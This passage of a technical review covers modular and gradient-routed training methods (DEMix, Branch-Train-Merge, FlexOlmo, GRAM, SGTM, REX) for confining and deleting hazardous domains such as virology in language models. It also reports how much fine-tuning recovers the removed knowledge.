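After the medical expert was removed, the model still had more than a quarter of what it had learned from medical papers, presumably in the shared attention layers and embeddings. For this reason, Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues warn that removing an expert does not guarantee complete forgetting. The figure for web pages exceeds 100%, perhaps because the retrained model could use its extra expert, the one for old books. If so, the other percentages are slightly too high.

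These results cover only the domain that lost its expert. Performance on other domains might also drop a little, because the largest model classifies Reddit text as about 80% Reddit, 11% web pages and 8% news, and so uses several experts for it. Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues also did not retrain the model on text from the removed domain, so their results don't show how quickly it would recover.

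Each new expert started as a copy of the existing expert closest to the new domain and was trained for an hour on eight GPUs with everything else frozen. Adding eight such experts lowered the largest model's perplexity on eight new domains from 17.0 to 12.5, while its perplexity on the original domains stayed at 13.4. By contrast, further training of a small joint model on a new domain made it worse on the old ones.

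The DEMix paper assumed that each domain has enough text to give every expert an equal amount. Hazardous subjects may not have enough, and the later GRAM study found that DEMix performed poorly when domains had very unequal amounts of text.

### Branch-Train-Merge: separate copies of a whole model

In DEMix, knowledge meant to be removed could survive in the shared layers. In *Branch-Train-Merge*, Li, Gururangan and colleagues (2022) separated the whole network instead. They used half of the training updates to train one seed model on all eight domains, then copied it eight times and continued training each copy independently on a single domain. They combined the copies' predictions, again weighting each by how likely the text was to come from its domain.

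The table gives perplexities for experts with 1.3 billion parameters on the eight training domains and on eight domains not seen in training.

| Model | Training domains | New domains |
|---|---|---|
| One jointly trained model | 14.2 | 18.4 |
| DEMix | 13.7 | 17.6 |
| Branch-Train-Merge, predictions combined | 13.0 | 16.3 |
| The same, with no seed phase | 13.3 | 17.8 |
| Eight copies trained on random shares of the text | 17.4 | 20.4 |

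The separate experts beat the joint model at every size tested, but the comparison matches them on training updates, not parameters. The eight experts have 10.4 billion parameters in total, and the joint model has 1.3 billion. The extra parameters can't explain the gain by themselves, and the division by domain evidently matters, because eight copies trained on random shares of the text did much worse than one joint model (last row).

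Removing an expert raised the average perplexity on its domain from 17.2 to 26.6 in the smallest models. The seed model had already seen all eight domains, so some of each domain's content remained in every copy of it. When Li, Gururangan and colleagues trained the seed only on JavaScript code, removal raised perplexity more, from 19.2 to 32.8. This seed made the complete set of experts worse (19.2 instead of 17.2), though still slightly better than joint training (19.8). They say that removal guarantees forgetting only if the seed corpus contained none of the domain, and that overlap between domains may weaken the effect.

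Removing a part without harming the rest is easier here than inside one network. The copies share no parameters after the seed phase, so deleting one can't damage the weights of another. The drawback is that every expert stores its own grammar and general knowledge. Deleting the medical expert also deletes its English, which does no harm because the seven other experts each have a copy.

They then extended the method to 64 domains, adding experts in four batches and starting each new expert from a weighted average of the existing ones. With 350 million parameters per expert and 22.4 billion in total, the set performed about as well as one jointly trained model with 1.3 billion parameters. Training the set took 2,565 GPU hours, compared with 6,144 for the joint model. The separately labelled domains included medicine, biology and a collection of COVID-19 papers, but the comparison with the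 joint model averages over domains, so it can't show how well these related domains separated.

### C-BTM: how many domains does a corpus have?

Sorting text by source requires source labels. In *Scaling Expert Language Models with Unsupervised Domain Discovery*, Gururangan, Li and colleagues (2023) replaced these labels with clusters, using a method called C-BTM. They grouped documents by the words they contain, giving more weight to distinctive words, into *k* clusters of roughly equal size. They then continued training a separate copy of an existing model, OPT, on each cluster. At every token, C-BTM combines the predictions of these copies, called experts, giving more weight to those whose cluster centres are closer to the preceding text.

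The experiments covered two corpora, the web pages of C4 and the academic papers of S2ORC, with up to 168 billion training tokens. Most runs used experts with 1.3 billion parameters, and some used 6.7 billion. Any number of clusters from 2 to 128 gave a lower perplexity than a single model trained on the same amount of text. Random clusters did worse than a single model, and the gap grew with the number of clusters.

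The best number of clusters increased with the amount of training text, reaching 16 at 168 billion tokens. Each expert then receives 10.5 billion tokens, whereas with 128 clusters it would receive only 1.3 billion. More clusters give each expert a narrower subject but less text to learn it from. A simple formula, which is only an illustration, captures this trade-off. Suppose that the extra loss with *k* clusters and *D* tokens is

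*a*/*k*^δ + *b*(*k*/*D*)^β,

where the first term is the cost of treating different kinds of text alike and the second is the cost of giving each expert too little text. Setting the slope with respect to *k* to zero gives a best *k* proportional to *D*^(β/(β+δ)). If the two exponents are equal, four times as much text doubles the best number of clusters.

This suggests that a corpus has no fixed number of domains. The best number was 16 for both C4 and S2ORC, even though C4 is drawn from across the web and S2ORC contains only academic writing. The training budget seems to have mattered more than the variety of the text. Domains can apparently be divided again and again, as long as there is enough text to train the smaller parts.

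This is discouraging for a narrow subject. If virology made up one token in 400, as in the earlier examples, the text would have to be divided into about 400 equal clusters for virology to get its own. With equal exponents, 400 clusters would become the best choice only at about 100 trillion tokens, seven times as much text as Llama 3 had. This estimate is crude, and it means only that training for the lowest average loss gives little reason to separate virology. A developer could still choose more clusters than the optimum, and the result may still be better than joint training, since even 128 clusters beat joint training at 168 billion tokens.

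The clusters also only partly matched academic fields. Environmental science and political science papers each fell mostly into one cluster, but computer science, physics and engineering papers were spread across several. On another corpus, experts trained on clusters did slightly better than experts trained on labelled sources, so the labels are not always the best way to divide the data.

Each expert did best on its own cluster. Some also did fairly well on other clusters, especially experts whose own clusters featured everyday words such as "just" and "like". Gururangan, Li and colleagues infer that developers could remove an expert without much effect on other content, but they left removal for future work. On six text-classification tasks, the most relevant of 16 experts averaged 65.4% correct, close to the 66.2% for a single model trained on all the clusters. Combining all 16 raised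 the average to 69.9%.

### Branch-Train-MiX: joining the copies into one network

Running several whole models at once takes a lot of compute, and developers can't fine-tune a collection of models as a unit. In *Branch-Train-MiX*, Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues (2024) combined the copies into a single mixture of experts. Starting from Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, they trained one copy on 201 billion tokens of mathematics, one on 210 billion tokens of code and one on 42 billion tokens of Wikipedia. They used the feed-forward blocks of the three copies and the original model as four experts, and averaged the attention weights. They then trained the combined model on 80 billion tokens from all the sources to train a router that selects among the experts.

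The unmerged copies are a good test of the first check. Each score in the table is the average of two tests in that area. The joint model is one dense model trained on the same text as the copies and on the final mixture.

| Model | Mathematics | Programming | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 2 | 8.6 | 16.8 | 37.4 |
| Joint model | 18.3 | 25.8 | 39.6 |
| Mathematics copy | 29.2 | 29.3 | 25.8 |
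| Code copy | 8.0 | 36.0 | 20.7 |
| Wikipedia copy | 7.4 | 13.1 | 39.5 |

The specialists beat the joint model by about ten points in mathematics and in programming. The competition for capacity described earlier may be one reason, since the joint model had to fit everything into the same 7 billion parameters. But the mathematics copy also beat the joint model at programming, which agrees with Hamidieh and colleagues' estimate that mathematics text helps a model to program. The code copy, however, was no better at mathematics than the original.

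Both specialists lost much of their factual knowledge, so neither could replace a general model. Sukhbaatar and colleagues report that the combined model recovered this knowledge and nearly matched the specialists in mathematics and code. It also did better on every task than a method that combined the copies' predictions.

However, the final joint training weakens the evidence for separability. The combined model is trained on code while the router, the averaged attention layers and all four experts can change, so what it learns about code may not stay in the code expert. Deleting that expert would no longer remove every weight that code has influenced. *Branch-Train-MiX* is therefore better evidence that separately trained parts can be recombined than that they can be removed.

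*BTS* (2025) joins the experts through small added layers instead. According to *MixtureKit* (2025), each layer maps the experts' internal vectors into the space of a central "hub" model and sets how much each expert contributes. With experts trained from 2.7-billion-parameter seed models, BTS had the best average score among the methods compared. On tasks that require two domains, the combined model sometimes beat every individual expert.

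### FlexOlmo: experts that never see each other's data

*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for organizations that can't share their text, such as hospitals, so the method has to work without joint training.

1. They trained a public model with 7 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens of web text, from which they had removed news and creative writing.
2. For each private dataset, they built a model with two experts, both copied from the public model. They froze one of them and all the attention layers, and trained the other, together with its row of the router, on 50 billion tokens of the private text.
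3. They put all the experts side by side and stacked the router's rows into one matrix. As an option, they adjusted the router afterwards on public text that resembled the private sets.

The frozen public expert acts as a common reference. Each new expert learns to work alongside it, and therefore indirectly alongside experts it has never met. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues first compared this with other methods on public text plus mathematics, educational text and code:

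| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Public model alone | 36.9 |
| Separate models, predictions combined as in Branch-Train-Merge | 43.4 |
| FlexOlmo | 47.8 |
| Joint mixture of experts, same computation, half the text | 46.3 |
| Joint mixture of experts, twice the computation, same text | 51.5 |

FlexOlmo scored slightly higher than the joint model trained with the same compute, but 3.7 points lower than the joint model trained on the same text. So training on these domains separately lowers the score, but the loss is small compared with the 10.9 points that the three experts added to the public model.

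Removing a dataset is cleaner than in DEMix because a private dataset changes only its own expert and router row, so deleting these deletes every weight that the dataset influenced. The model may still have learned similar things from public text. When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert from the full version, which has seven private sets, scores on news writing fell and scores on unrelated tasks stayed about the same.

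Removing the news expert was an easy test because the expert added little. The public model scored 76.0 on news writing with no news text in its training, and the full model scored 80.7. The gap was much larger in mathematics, where the public model scored 8.2 and the full model 48.5. Removing the mathematics expert would have been a harder test of whether other abilities, such as general reasoning, depend on it. The mathematics expert by itself scored 45.6 on a set of reasoning puzzles, against 35.7 for the public model, which suggests that some of them do.

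### BAR: adding experts to a finished model

FlexOlmo's recipe did not work for later stages of training, in which developers teach a model to follow instructions or use tools. In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) adapted it in a method called BAR. They started with a finished chat model of 7 billion parameters and trained experts for mathematics, code, tool use and safety. The mathematics and code experts first went through mid-training, which is further pretraining on specialist text. The tool-use expert scored 20.3 on tool use when they froze all the shared layers, as in FlexOlmo, and 46.4 when they unfroze the embeddings and the output layer. For reinforcement learning, they had to unfreeze the attention layers as well. Feed-forward blocks may be a reasonable place to confine knowledge, but some new behaviour apparently requires changes to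 other parts of the model.

They averaged the shared layers that had diverged and trained only a small router on 5% of the instruction data. The table shows the average over seven categories of tests and the scores in three of them:

| Model | Average | Mathematics | Code | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial chat model | 31.3 | 23.6 | 11.8 | 48.9 |
| BAR, all experts | 49.1 | 56.2 | 49.9 | 38.7 |
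| Full retraining on all domains | 50.5 | 55.9 | 59.6 | 43.2 |
| Separate models with averaged weights, after mid-training | 6.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 5.9 |
| Separate models with averaged weights, no mid-training | 36.9 | 32.9 | 25.1 | 42.6 |

Mathematics passed the first check, but code fell almost ten points short of joint retraining. The domains don't all separate equally well, even if the overall averages are close. The difference might arise because code benefits from the other domains' text, or because of details of the training recipes.

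Adding the experts one at a time tests what each contributes, much as removing them would. Adding the code expert raised the model's code score from 20.2 to 48.1 and barely changed its mathematics score, which went from 57.9 to 58.5. Morrison and colleagues conclude that the experts don't interfere with each other, which is fair for the four trained domains. But general chat scores dropped from 48.9 to 43.4 with the mathematics expert, then to 38.5 with the code expert, and never recovered. Full retraining also lowered chat scores, but by less.

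### How much shared training do the experts need?

All of the main results after DEMix depend on a seed model. Li, Gururangan and colleagues varied the share of training used for the seed model while keeping total training fixed. Combined predictions were best when the seed phase took about 40–60% of the updates, and performance changed little between 20% and 80%. Even a 10% seed phase gave strong gains over none.

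Without a seed phase, the experts' combined predictions on the training domains still beat the joint model's at every size, and at 1.3 billion parameters they nearly matched those of experts with a seed. They were clearly worse on new domains, at 17.8 against 16.3. Parts can therefore be separated without shared training if each is allowed to learn language for itself, but they then generalize less well.

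The choice of seed text mattered little. Even with a seed trained only on JavaScript, experts on court opinions and medical papers beat joint training on average. The seed may help more by giving experts a good starting point for learning than by giving them any particular knowledge, though Li, Gururangan and colleagues leave open what it contributes.

Later methods rely on much more shared training. Each FlexOlmo expert was trained on 1 trillion shared tokens and 50 billion of its own, so about 95% of its training was common to all the experts. BAR starts from a finished model whose pretraining already included some mathematics and code. These experiments show that what a domain adds to a broadly trained model can be kept separate, but they give much less evidence about whether the domain as a whole could be.

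Deleting an expert would remove hazardous knowledge only if the seed were free of it. If a developer trained the seed on ordinary web text and then added a virology expert, deleting the expert would leave the virology in the seed. To avoid this, the developer would first have to filter virology out of the seed's corpus, and any virology the filter missed would end up in the shared part of the model.

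### Why averaging weights can fail

Averaging experts' weights is very different from combining their predictions. When Li, Gururangan and colleagues averaged the weights of experts trained without a seed phase, perplexity rose into the thousands, even though all the experts had started from the same random weights.

A network with two neurons shows how this can happen. Let its output be ReLU(*w*₁*x*) + ReLU(*w*₂*x*).

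1. Copy A learns *w*₁ = 1 and *w*₂ = −1. One neuron handles positive inputs and the other handles negative ones, so the output is always the size of *x* without its sign.
2. Copy B learns *w*₁ = −1 and *w*₂ = 1. It computes exactly the same function, with the neurons' jobs swapped.
3. Averaging their outputs gives the right answer. Averaging their weights gives *w*₁ = *w*₂ = 0, and the output is zero for every input.

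Two copies of a model can behave identically even though neurons in the same position do different jobs. A seed phase helps because it settles which neurons do which jobs before the copies train separately. Li, Gururangan and colleagues connect their result to earlier findings that averaging works only when models share part of their training trajectory.

The first-order formula for lazy training explains why small changes are safe. If two copies have moved from the seed weights *w*₀ by δ₁ and δ₂, the formula gives

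*f*(*w*₀ + (δ₁ + δ₂)/2) ≈ ½ *f*(*w*₀ + δ₁) + ½ *f*(*w*₀ + δ₂).

Averaging the copies' weights is almost the same as averaging their outputs as long as training hasn't changed their internal features much. Learning a new domain thoroughly tends to change them. This fits the BAR experiments, in which averaging was mediocre after light training and very poor after mid-training. It also fits FlexOlmo, where the average score fell to 38.8 when Shi, Bhagia and colleagues trained the experts without the frozen public expert.

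Even when averaging works, it dilutes what each expert has learned. With a seed phase and 1.3 billion parameters per expert, giving all eight experts equal weight produced a perplexity of 18.0 on the training domains, worse than the joint model's 14.2. Weighting the experts by their relevance to the text lowered it to 13.4. Using only the most relevant expert gave 13.8, so most of the improvement came from choosing the right one.

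### Sources are not subjects

Sources of text differ in format and style as well as subject, and an expert can specialize in any of these. A clean split between court opinions and Reddit comments therefore doesn't imply an equally clean split between two subjects in the same kind of document. The removal results from DEMix hint at this difference, since the shared layers retained more from the two collections of academic papers than from the court opinions or the reviews.

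The closest these methods come to virology is a collection of COVID-19 papers that Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues added to DEMix as a new domain. The model classified the text as a mixture of medical papers and news, so they copied the medical expert and trained the copy on the COVID-19 papers. In the smallest model, this worked better than further training the whole joint model, which also became worse on its original domains. A narrow subject can thus have its own module, but this one began as a complete copy of the medical expert, which stayed in the model. Deleting the new module would remove only what the COVID-19 papers had added, and any virology learned from the original medical papers would remain in the medical expert.

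## Can hazardous domains be kept apart when training is told where to put them?

Gradient routing trains one shared network and uses labels on the text to decide which weights each passage may change. This avoids the duplication that would leave virology knowledge in DEMix's medical expert.

### How gradient routing works

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced the method, which has four steps:

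1. Label the text, for example as virology or not.
2. Set aside some units for the labelled domain, such as a few extra neurons in several layers.
3. Run each passage through the whole network as usual. When the training signal travels back from the loss to the weights, block it from the weights that passages with this label may not change.
4. After training, delete the units set aside for the domain.

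The blocking happens in the chain rule that gradient descent uses. If *v* is one component of the network and the components *u* receive its output, the routed gradient is

∂*L*/∂*v* = Σ α_*vu* · ∂*L*/∂*u* · ∂*u*/∂*v*,

where the sum runs over all the *u*. With every α equal to 1, this is ordinary training. An α of 0 stops the signal on that connection. Developers choose the α values according to each passage's label.

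For example, suppose a network's output on virology text is *a* + *b*, where *a* is an ordinary weight and *b* is a weight set aside for virology. The correct output is 1, and training on other text has left *a* at 0.5 and *b* at 0.

| | *a* | *b* | Output | Output after deleting *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any virology text | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| After ordinary training on virology | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 |
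| After routed training on virology | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

Ordinary training splits the correction between the two weights, so deleting *b* removes only half of what the model learned from the virology text. The same deletion removes all of it after routed training, which puts the whole correction in *b*.

Cloud and colleagues first tried this on pictures of handwritten digits. They trained a network to compress each picture into 32 numbers and redraw it, and routed the digits 0–4 to one half of the numbers and 5–9 to the other. A separate network given only the second half could redraw 5–9 but drew almost the same picture for every digit from 0 to 4. Routing separated the two groups even though they have enough in common that a network trained on one can redraw the other fairly well.

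They then applied the method to virology in a language model with 0.7 billion parameters. They labelled only 20 tokens, including "virus", "influenza", "DNA" and "cell", and routed them to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. The table gives the loss in nats on biology papers from the WMDP collection and on ordinary educational web pages:

| Text | Before deletion | After deletion | After brief retraining |
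|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology papers | 2.596 | 4.283 | 2.778 |
| Educational web pages | 2.925 | 4.864 | 2.957 |

Deleting the neurons at first raised the loss more on web pages than on the biology papers. Cloud and colleagues then retrained the model for 32 steps on web pages and 20 steps on two of the biology papers. The loss on web pages almost returned to normal, while the loss on biology stayed 0.18 nats higher. Leaving the 20 labelled tokens out of the calculation only reduced this gap to 0.17 nats, so the neurons had learned more than those words. Without a model trained on filtered text for comparison, it is hard to tell how much of the model's virology knowledge the 0.18 nats represent.

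In the discussion of *Gradient Routing* on the forum LessWrong, a team member acknowledged that their way of applying the method had hurt a small story-writing model a lot, and expected better results from masking weight gradients instead of activation gradients.

### Absorption

Routing is more useful when labels are incomplete, because developers who could label all the virology text could remove it from the training data instead. Cloud and colleagues trained a 28-million-parameter model on children's stories and treated the fifth of them that mentioned trees, forests or woodland as the domain to remove. When some of these forest stories had no label, routing them to one part of the model and deleting that part raised the loss on forest stories more than filtering did, but the model performed worse on the other stories.

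They explain this by absorption, the tendency of unlabelled text from a domain to update the part already specialized for it. Labelled text creates useful features in the units set aside. Those units are also active on unlabelled text from the same domain, so the model already predicts that text fairly well. Because the remaining error is small, other parts of the model learn little about the domain. In the example above, the output is already correct for an unlabelled virology passage that arrives after routed training, so neither weight changes. A filtered model has only *a*, so training on the same passage would push *a* towards 1.

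Absorption therefore requires the specialized part to be active on unlabelled text. DEMix uses only one expert per passage, so unlabelled stories trained the general expert. Deleting the specialized expert then removed the domain only when every story was labelled.

Absorption can also draw in more than developers intend. In a 303-million-parameter model, Cloud and colleagues routed only the token "California" to a single entry of the token vector. After training, the tokens most closely aligned with that entry included Oregon, Texas and Sacramento. A virology module might absorb immunology or cell biology in the same way.

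Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, measured absorption more directly, using a variant called selective gradient masking (SGTM). It computes all the gradients normally and then sets those of the protected weights to zero, so the remaining updates are undistorted. For some clearly benign text, SGTM also switches off the set-aside units, which teaches the rest of the network to work without them. On ambiguous text, it updates all the weights.

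Shilov and colleagues trained a 64-million-parameter model on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the domain to remove. They reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 neurons in each layer for Spanish, and left a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved parts, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens, so only about 0.7% of the unlabelled text had in effect leaked into the rest of the network. With filtering, the figure would be 100%, because every missed token trains the whole model. Leakage fell as they increased the model size from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

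They then gave a trained model unlabelled text and compared the size of the updates to each part. Spanish text changed the Spanish part much more than English text did, which is consistent with absorption. But the rest of the network received updates of similar size from both languages. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of the updates matters as well as their size.

Spanish is an easy case because it has its own vocabulary and the same stories appeared in both languages, so language varied independently of content. Virology and general biology don't vary independently in this way.

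### GRAM: a core network with four small modules

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, tested routing on real technical text. Their method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), gives each layer a large core block and one small module for each domain to be controlled. The layer's output is

*h*_out = *E*_core(*h*) + Σ *m_i E_i*(*h*),

where *m_i* is 1 if module *i* is on and 0 if it is off. There is no trained router, because the label on the text decides which module to use.

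The main model had 800 million parameters. Its four domains were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language rare enough to stand in for specialized code. Each module was a tenth as wide as the core block. The core text was about 16 billion tokens of educational web pages, code in other languages and general scientific papers. Each domain had about 40 million tokens, or one for every 400 core tokens, the share assumed for virology in earlier examples. Roland and colleagues included the general papers so that the modules would not merely learn what academic papers look like.

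| Text in the batch | Parts that process it | Parts that it updates |
|---|---|---|
| Core text | The core, plus one random module in a fifth of batches | All the active parts |
| Virology | The core and the virology module | The module always, the core in half of batches |

The separation is deliberately incomplete, since half of the virology batches also train the core. Switching on a random module during some core batches prevents the modules from disturbing the model's handling of ordinary text.

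### What a compute ratio means

Like Rathi and Radford, Roland and colleagues convert each loss into the amount of ordinary training that would produce it:

1. Train a standard model on all the text and record its loss on each domain as training proceeds.
2. Fit the curve *L*(*s*) = *A*(*s* + *s*₀)^−α, where *s* is the number of training steps and *A*, *s*₀ and α are constants.
3. For the model being tested, use the curve to find the step at which the standard model had the same loss.
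4. Divide this by the corresponding figure for the standard model's final loss.

The result is the compute ratio. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *s*₀ is 0 and α is 0.1, that the standard model finishes with a loss of 2.50 on virology, and that the model without its virology module has a loss of 2.63. The ratio is (2.50/2.63)^10 ≈ 0.60, so the model without the module does as well on virology as the standard model did 60% of the way through training. The ratio should be high for domains the developer wants to keep and low for those to be removed. Models learn part of a removed domain from other text, so the realistic target is the ratio of a model trained on filtered text, not 0.

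### GRAM compared with filtering

In a preliminary experiment, Roland and colleagues trained models of about 26 million parameters on children's stories, with four story topics as the domains. They compared GRAM with filtering and with MaxEnt, an unlearning method that makes a finished model's predictions on the unwanted text as uncertain as possible. The table gives compute ratios:

| Method | Other stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Topics removed, after fine-tuning on them |
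|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM nearly matched filtering in every column, while brief fine-tuning undid almost all of MaxEnt's effect. The removed topics still had a ratio of 0.78 in the filtered models, which were never trained on them, because a model can learn most of what it needs to tell a story about aliens from stories about other things.

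The 800-million-parameter model gave a similar result on the four technical domains. GRAM and filtering had roughly equal ratios for the core text, the domains kept and the domains removed. Filtering required five training runs to produce five versions of the model, one without any of the domains and one for each domain. GRAM produced all five in one run, using as much computation as training one ordinary model. Developers could also switch on several modules at once without making the model worse at any domain, even though it had never trained with all of them on.

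Another method, FT-LoRA, also came close to filtering. It trains a model on the core text alone, freezes it, and then fine-tunes a small set of extra weights for each domain. This makes GRAM's result less distinctive, because developers with complete labels can apparently get much the same separation by withholding the domain until the end. But combining the extra weights for several domains generally made FT-LoRA worse.

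### When half the labels are missing

Roland and colleagues then removed half the labels in a 400-million-parameter version. Filtering and FT-LoRA treated the unlabelled text as core text, while GRAM ran it through the core and all the modules and let it update them all. With all the modules deleted, GRAM's average compute ratio on the four domains was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and FT-LoRA (lower is better). Its ratio on the core text was 0.96, only slightly below the 0.99 for filtering, so general damage does not explain the removal.

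Roland and colleagues attribute the difference to absorption but have not tested this directly. They also had to shrink each module to 1.25% of an ordinary block's width to get good results in this test. In the invented example above, ratios of 0.60 and 0.85 correspond to losses of 2.63 and 2.54, so the gap between the methods could be less than 0.1 nats.

The test also removed labels without regard to content. A real classifier will more often miss text unlike its labelled examples, such as a hazardous detail in a paper on farming. The module may be less active on such text and so absorb less of it. The test is therefore good evidence that GRAM tolerates incomplete labelling, but weaker evidence that it tolerates a classifier's systematic omissions.

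### Does the separation hold as models grow?

Roland and colleagues repeated the experiment at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Larger models received proportionally more text, following compute-optimal training, and the four domains together always had 1% as many tokens as the core. As the models grew, the compute ratio on removed domains fell, while the ratios on the core text and the retained domain stayed high. GRAM and FT-LoRA stayed close to the filtered models at every size. Roland and colleagues attribute the falling ratio to larger models learning more of what only the domain's text can teach, as the earlier filtering experiments also suggested.

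This is encouraging, but the comparison kept virology and removed the other three domains, so it shows that cybersecurity papers, nuclear physics and Lisp became easier to separate, not that virology did. At 2 and 5 billion parameters, each method had only one training run. GRAM also did unexpectedly well on virology at the largest size. Roland and colleagues attribute this to a change in how they combined gradients, which gave the module more virology training than they intended.

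The removed domains also became harder to recover by fine-tuning as the models grew, but some of this improvement was inevitable because the test always used about 0.5 million tokens per domain. That was over a fifth of the domain's original text at 50 million parameters, but only about 0.2% at 5 billion. An attacker could use far more, as O'Brien and colleagues did in *Deep Ignorance*.

### Which words the model loses

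To see what deleting a module removes, Roland and colleagues compared the loss on each token of a few short sentences with and without it. In a sentence about how a herpes virus lies dormant, the loss rose most on words such as "latency", "expression" and "viral". In a nuclear physics sentence, it rose on "fission" and "scission". The loss on grammatical words and general vocabulary hardly changed. Switching the module back on restored the lost predictions.

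This suggests that the module holds only the narrow part of the domain that the core's general skills don't cover. But the sentences were short definitions chosen to illustrate the effect, and filtering, FT-LoRA and MaxEnt produced much the same pattern, so the concentration seems to come more from the domain's text than from the modules. Words may also be a poor measure of hazardous ability, since a protocol can consist almost entirely of common words in an uncommon order.

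Shilov and colleagues studied the same question statistically, using biology articles from Wikipedia. After deletion, losses rose broadly across tokens rather than sharply on a few. The two results are compatible, because a moderate rise on many technical words would look sparse in a single sentence but broad across the whole collection of articles.

### The cost to neighbouring subjects

Roland and colleagues did not report how deleting the virology module affected the rest of biology, but the Wikipedia experiment gives a better idea of such side effects. Shilov and colleagues trained models of 254 million parameters on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the tokens. Wikipedia's own classifier gave each article only one topic label, so a medical article could contain a lot of unlabelled biology. The researchers compared SGTM with a weak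 filter, which removed only the biology articles, and a strict one, which also removed articles on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment.

SGTM had the highest loss on biology of the three methods, and its loss on the neighbouring subjects fell between the two filters'. It learned some medicine and chemistry from articles that the strict filter removed, but learned less biology from them than the model with the weak filter did. At any given level of performance on the neighbouring subjects, SGTM's loss on biology was higher than either filter's. SGTM also did better than the original form of gradient routing.

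But the model did get worse at neighbouring subjects. Even the weak filter, which left every medical and chemical article in place, made it worse at them than training on everything did. Some of what a model knows about medicine comes from biology articles, so routing or filtering that removes what those articles teach removes that medical knowledge too. SGTM also slowed learning on general subjects such as history and culture, by an amount equivalent to losing 5% or 6% of the training computation.

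Shilov and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on an equal mixture of biology and other text until its biology loss matched that of an ordinary model:

| Model | Biology tokens needed to recover |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model after RMU unlearning | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 92 million |
| SGTM | 92 million |

The whole corpus contained about 137 million biology tokens, so recovery took about two-thirds as much biology text as the original training data held. SGTM comes close to passing the removability test, because relearning biology took about as much text as it did for models that had barely seen the subject. Some of SGTM's resistance may come from its slightly worse general performance. When Shilov and colleagues compared it with a filtered model whose training was stopped early to make it equally weak on general text, the two recovered at similar speeds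 towards the end.

### Moving knowledge out of a finished model

Gradient routing from the start of pretraining is no help with models that already exist. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, tried to move hazardous knowledge into removable experts after pretraining, using a method called REX. They applied it to three open mixture-of-experts models, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, Intern-S2 and Gemma-4-26B-A4B:

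1. Find the experts that hazardous text uses much more than general text does. Copy eight of them in each layer as new experts and weaken the originals.
2. Continue training on both kinds of text. Hazardous text updates only the new experts, and general text updates only the original ones and can't use the new ones. Extra loss terms teach the router to respect the division.
3. Delete the new experts.
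4. Apply RMU, the unlearning method, to some of the experts that remain.

The Qwen model's results on hazardous biology show how much each step contributed. Scores are percentages of correct answers, and guessing gives 25%.

| Version of the model | Hazardous biology (WMDP) | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2 | 82.4 |
| New experts deleted | 62.9 | 78.6 |
| New experts deleted, then RMU | 32.4 | 77.2 |
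| RMU alone, applied to the original | 41.6 | 81.8 |
| Deleted and cleaned, with the new experts put back | 80.8 | 80.1 |

Deleting the new experts left about 65% of the original model's margin over guessing, with a range of 56% to 90% across the three models and two hazardous subjects, biology and cybersecurity. Most of the measured knowledge was therefore still in the original parts of the network, and RMU did much of the removal. The new experts still matter, because deleting the same number of randomly chosen experts in Intern-S2 hardly changed the score.

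Jin and colleagues conclude from the last row of the table that the new experts store the knowledge. This is plausible, but those experts also trained on the hazardous text during step 2, so they may have learned it then instead of receiving it from the original experts. Putting the new experts back may also work partly because the router can then send hazardous tokens around the experts that RMU disrupted.

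Most of the loss in general knowledge was in the subjects closest to the target. Ten biology and health subjects make up 15% of the MMLU questions but accounted for 57–75% of the decline after biology was removed. In Intern-S2, deleting experts took away more of the legitimate biology than suppressing answers with RMU did. The score on these subjects was 68.2% after deletion and cleaning and 85.8% after RMU alone, while scores on all other subjects differed by only one point.

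Jin and colleagues then tested whether the hazardous knowledge would return after 250 million tokens of ordinary fine-tuning on instructions, from which they had removed life-science material. The order of the steps turned out to matter a great deal:

| Hazardous biology score | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| REX before fine-tuning | 32.4 | 29.6 | 33.6 |
| Fine-tuned with the new experts attached, which were then deleted | 42.8 | 55.0 | 41.3 |
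| Fine-tuned after the new experts were deleted | 63.0 | 64.6 | 55.7 |
| RMU alone, then fine-tuned | 78.8 | 81.0 | 71.5 |

Jin and colleagues emphasize the second row, which shows what a developer would get by fine-tuning a model before releasing it. But anyone who downloads the released model has to fine-tune it without the new experts, so the third row applies to them. In that row, the Qwen model regained about 31 points from text that wasn't about biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, by contrast, filtered models learned nothing about the hazardous subjects from unrelated articles. It is much easier to keep knowledge out of shared weights than to remove it afterwards. Relocation after pretraining protects better than unlearning alone, but it leaves behind knowledge that training can bring back.

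### What the domains stand for

Each domain in GRAM is a collection of documents, and the virology domain consists of virology papers from the archive Europe PMC. Anything about viruses on the educational web pages therefore counted as core text, so the model without a virology module could still learn school-level virology from those pages, as could the filtered model it imitates. The general papers in the core came from arXiv, which holds far more physics and computer science than laboratory biology. The virology module may therefore have learned the vocabulary of biomedical papers in general, and how these models would do on cell biology papers is unknown.

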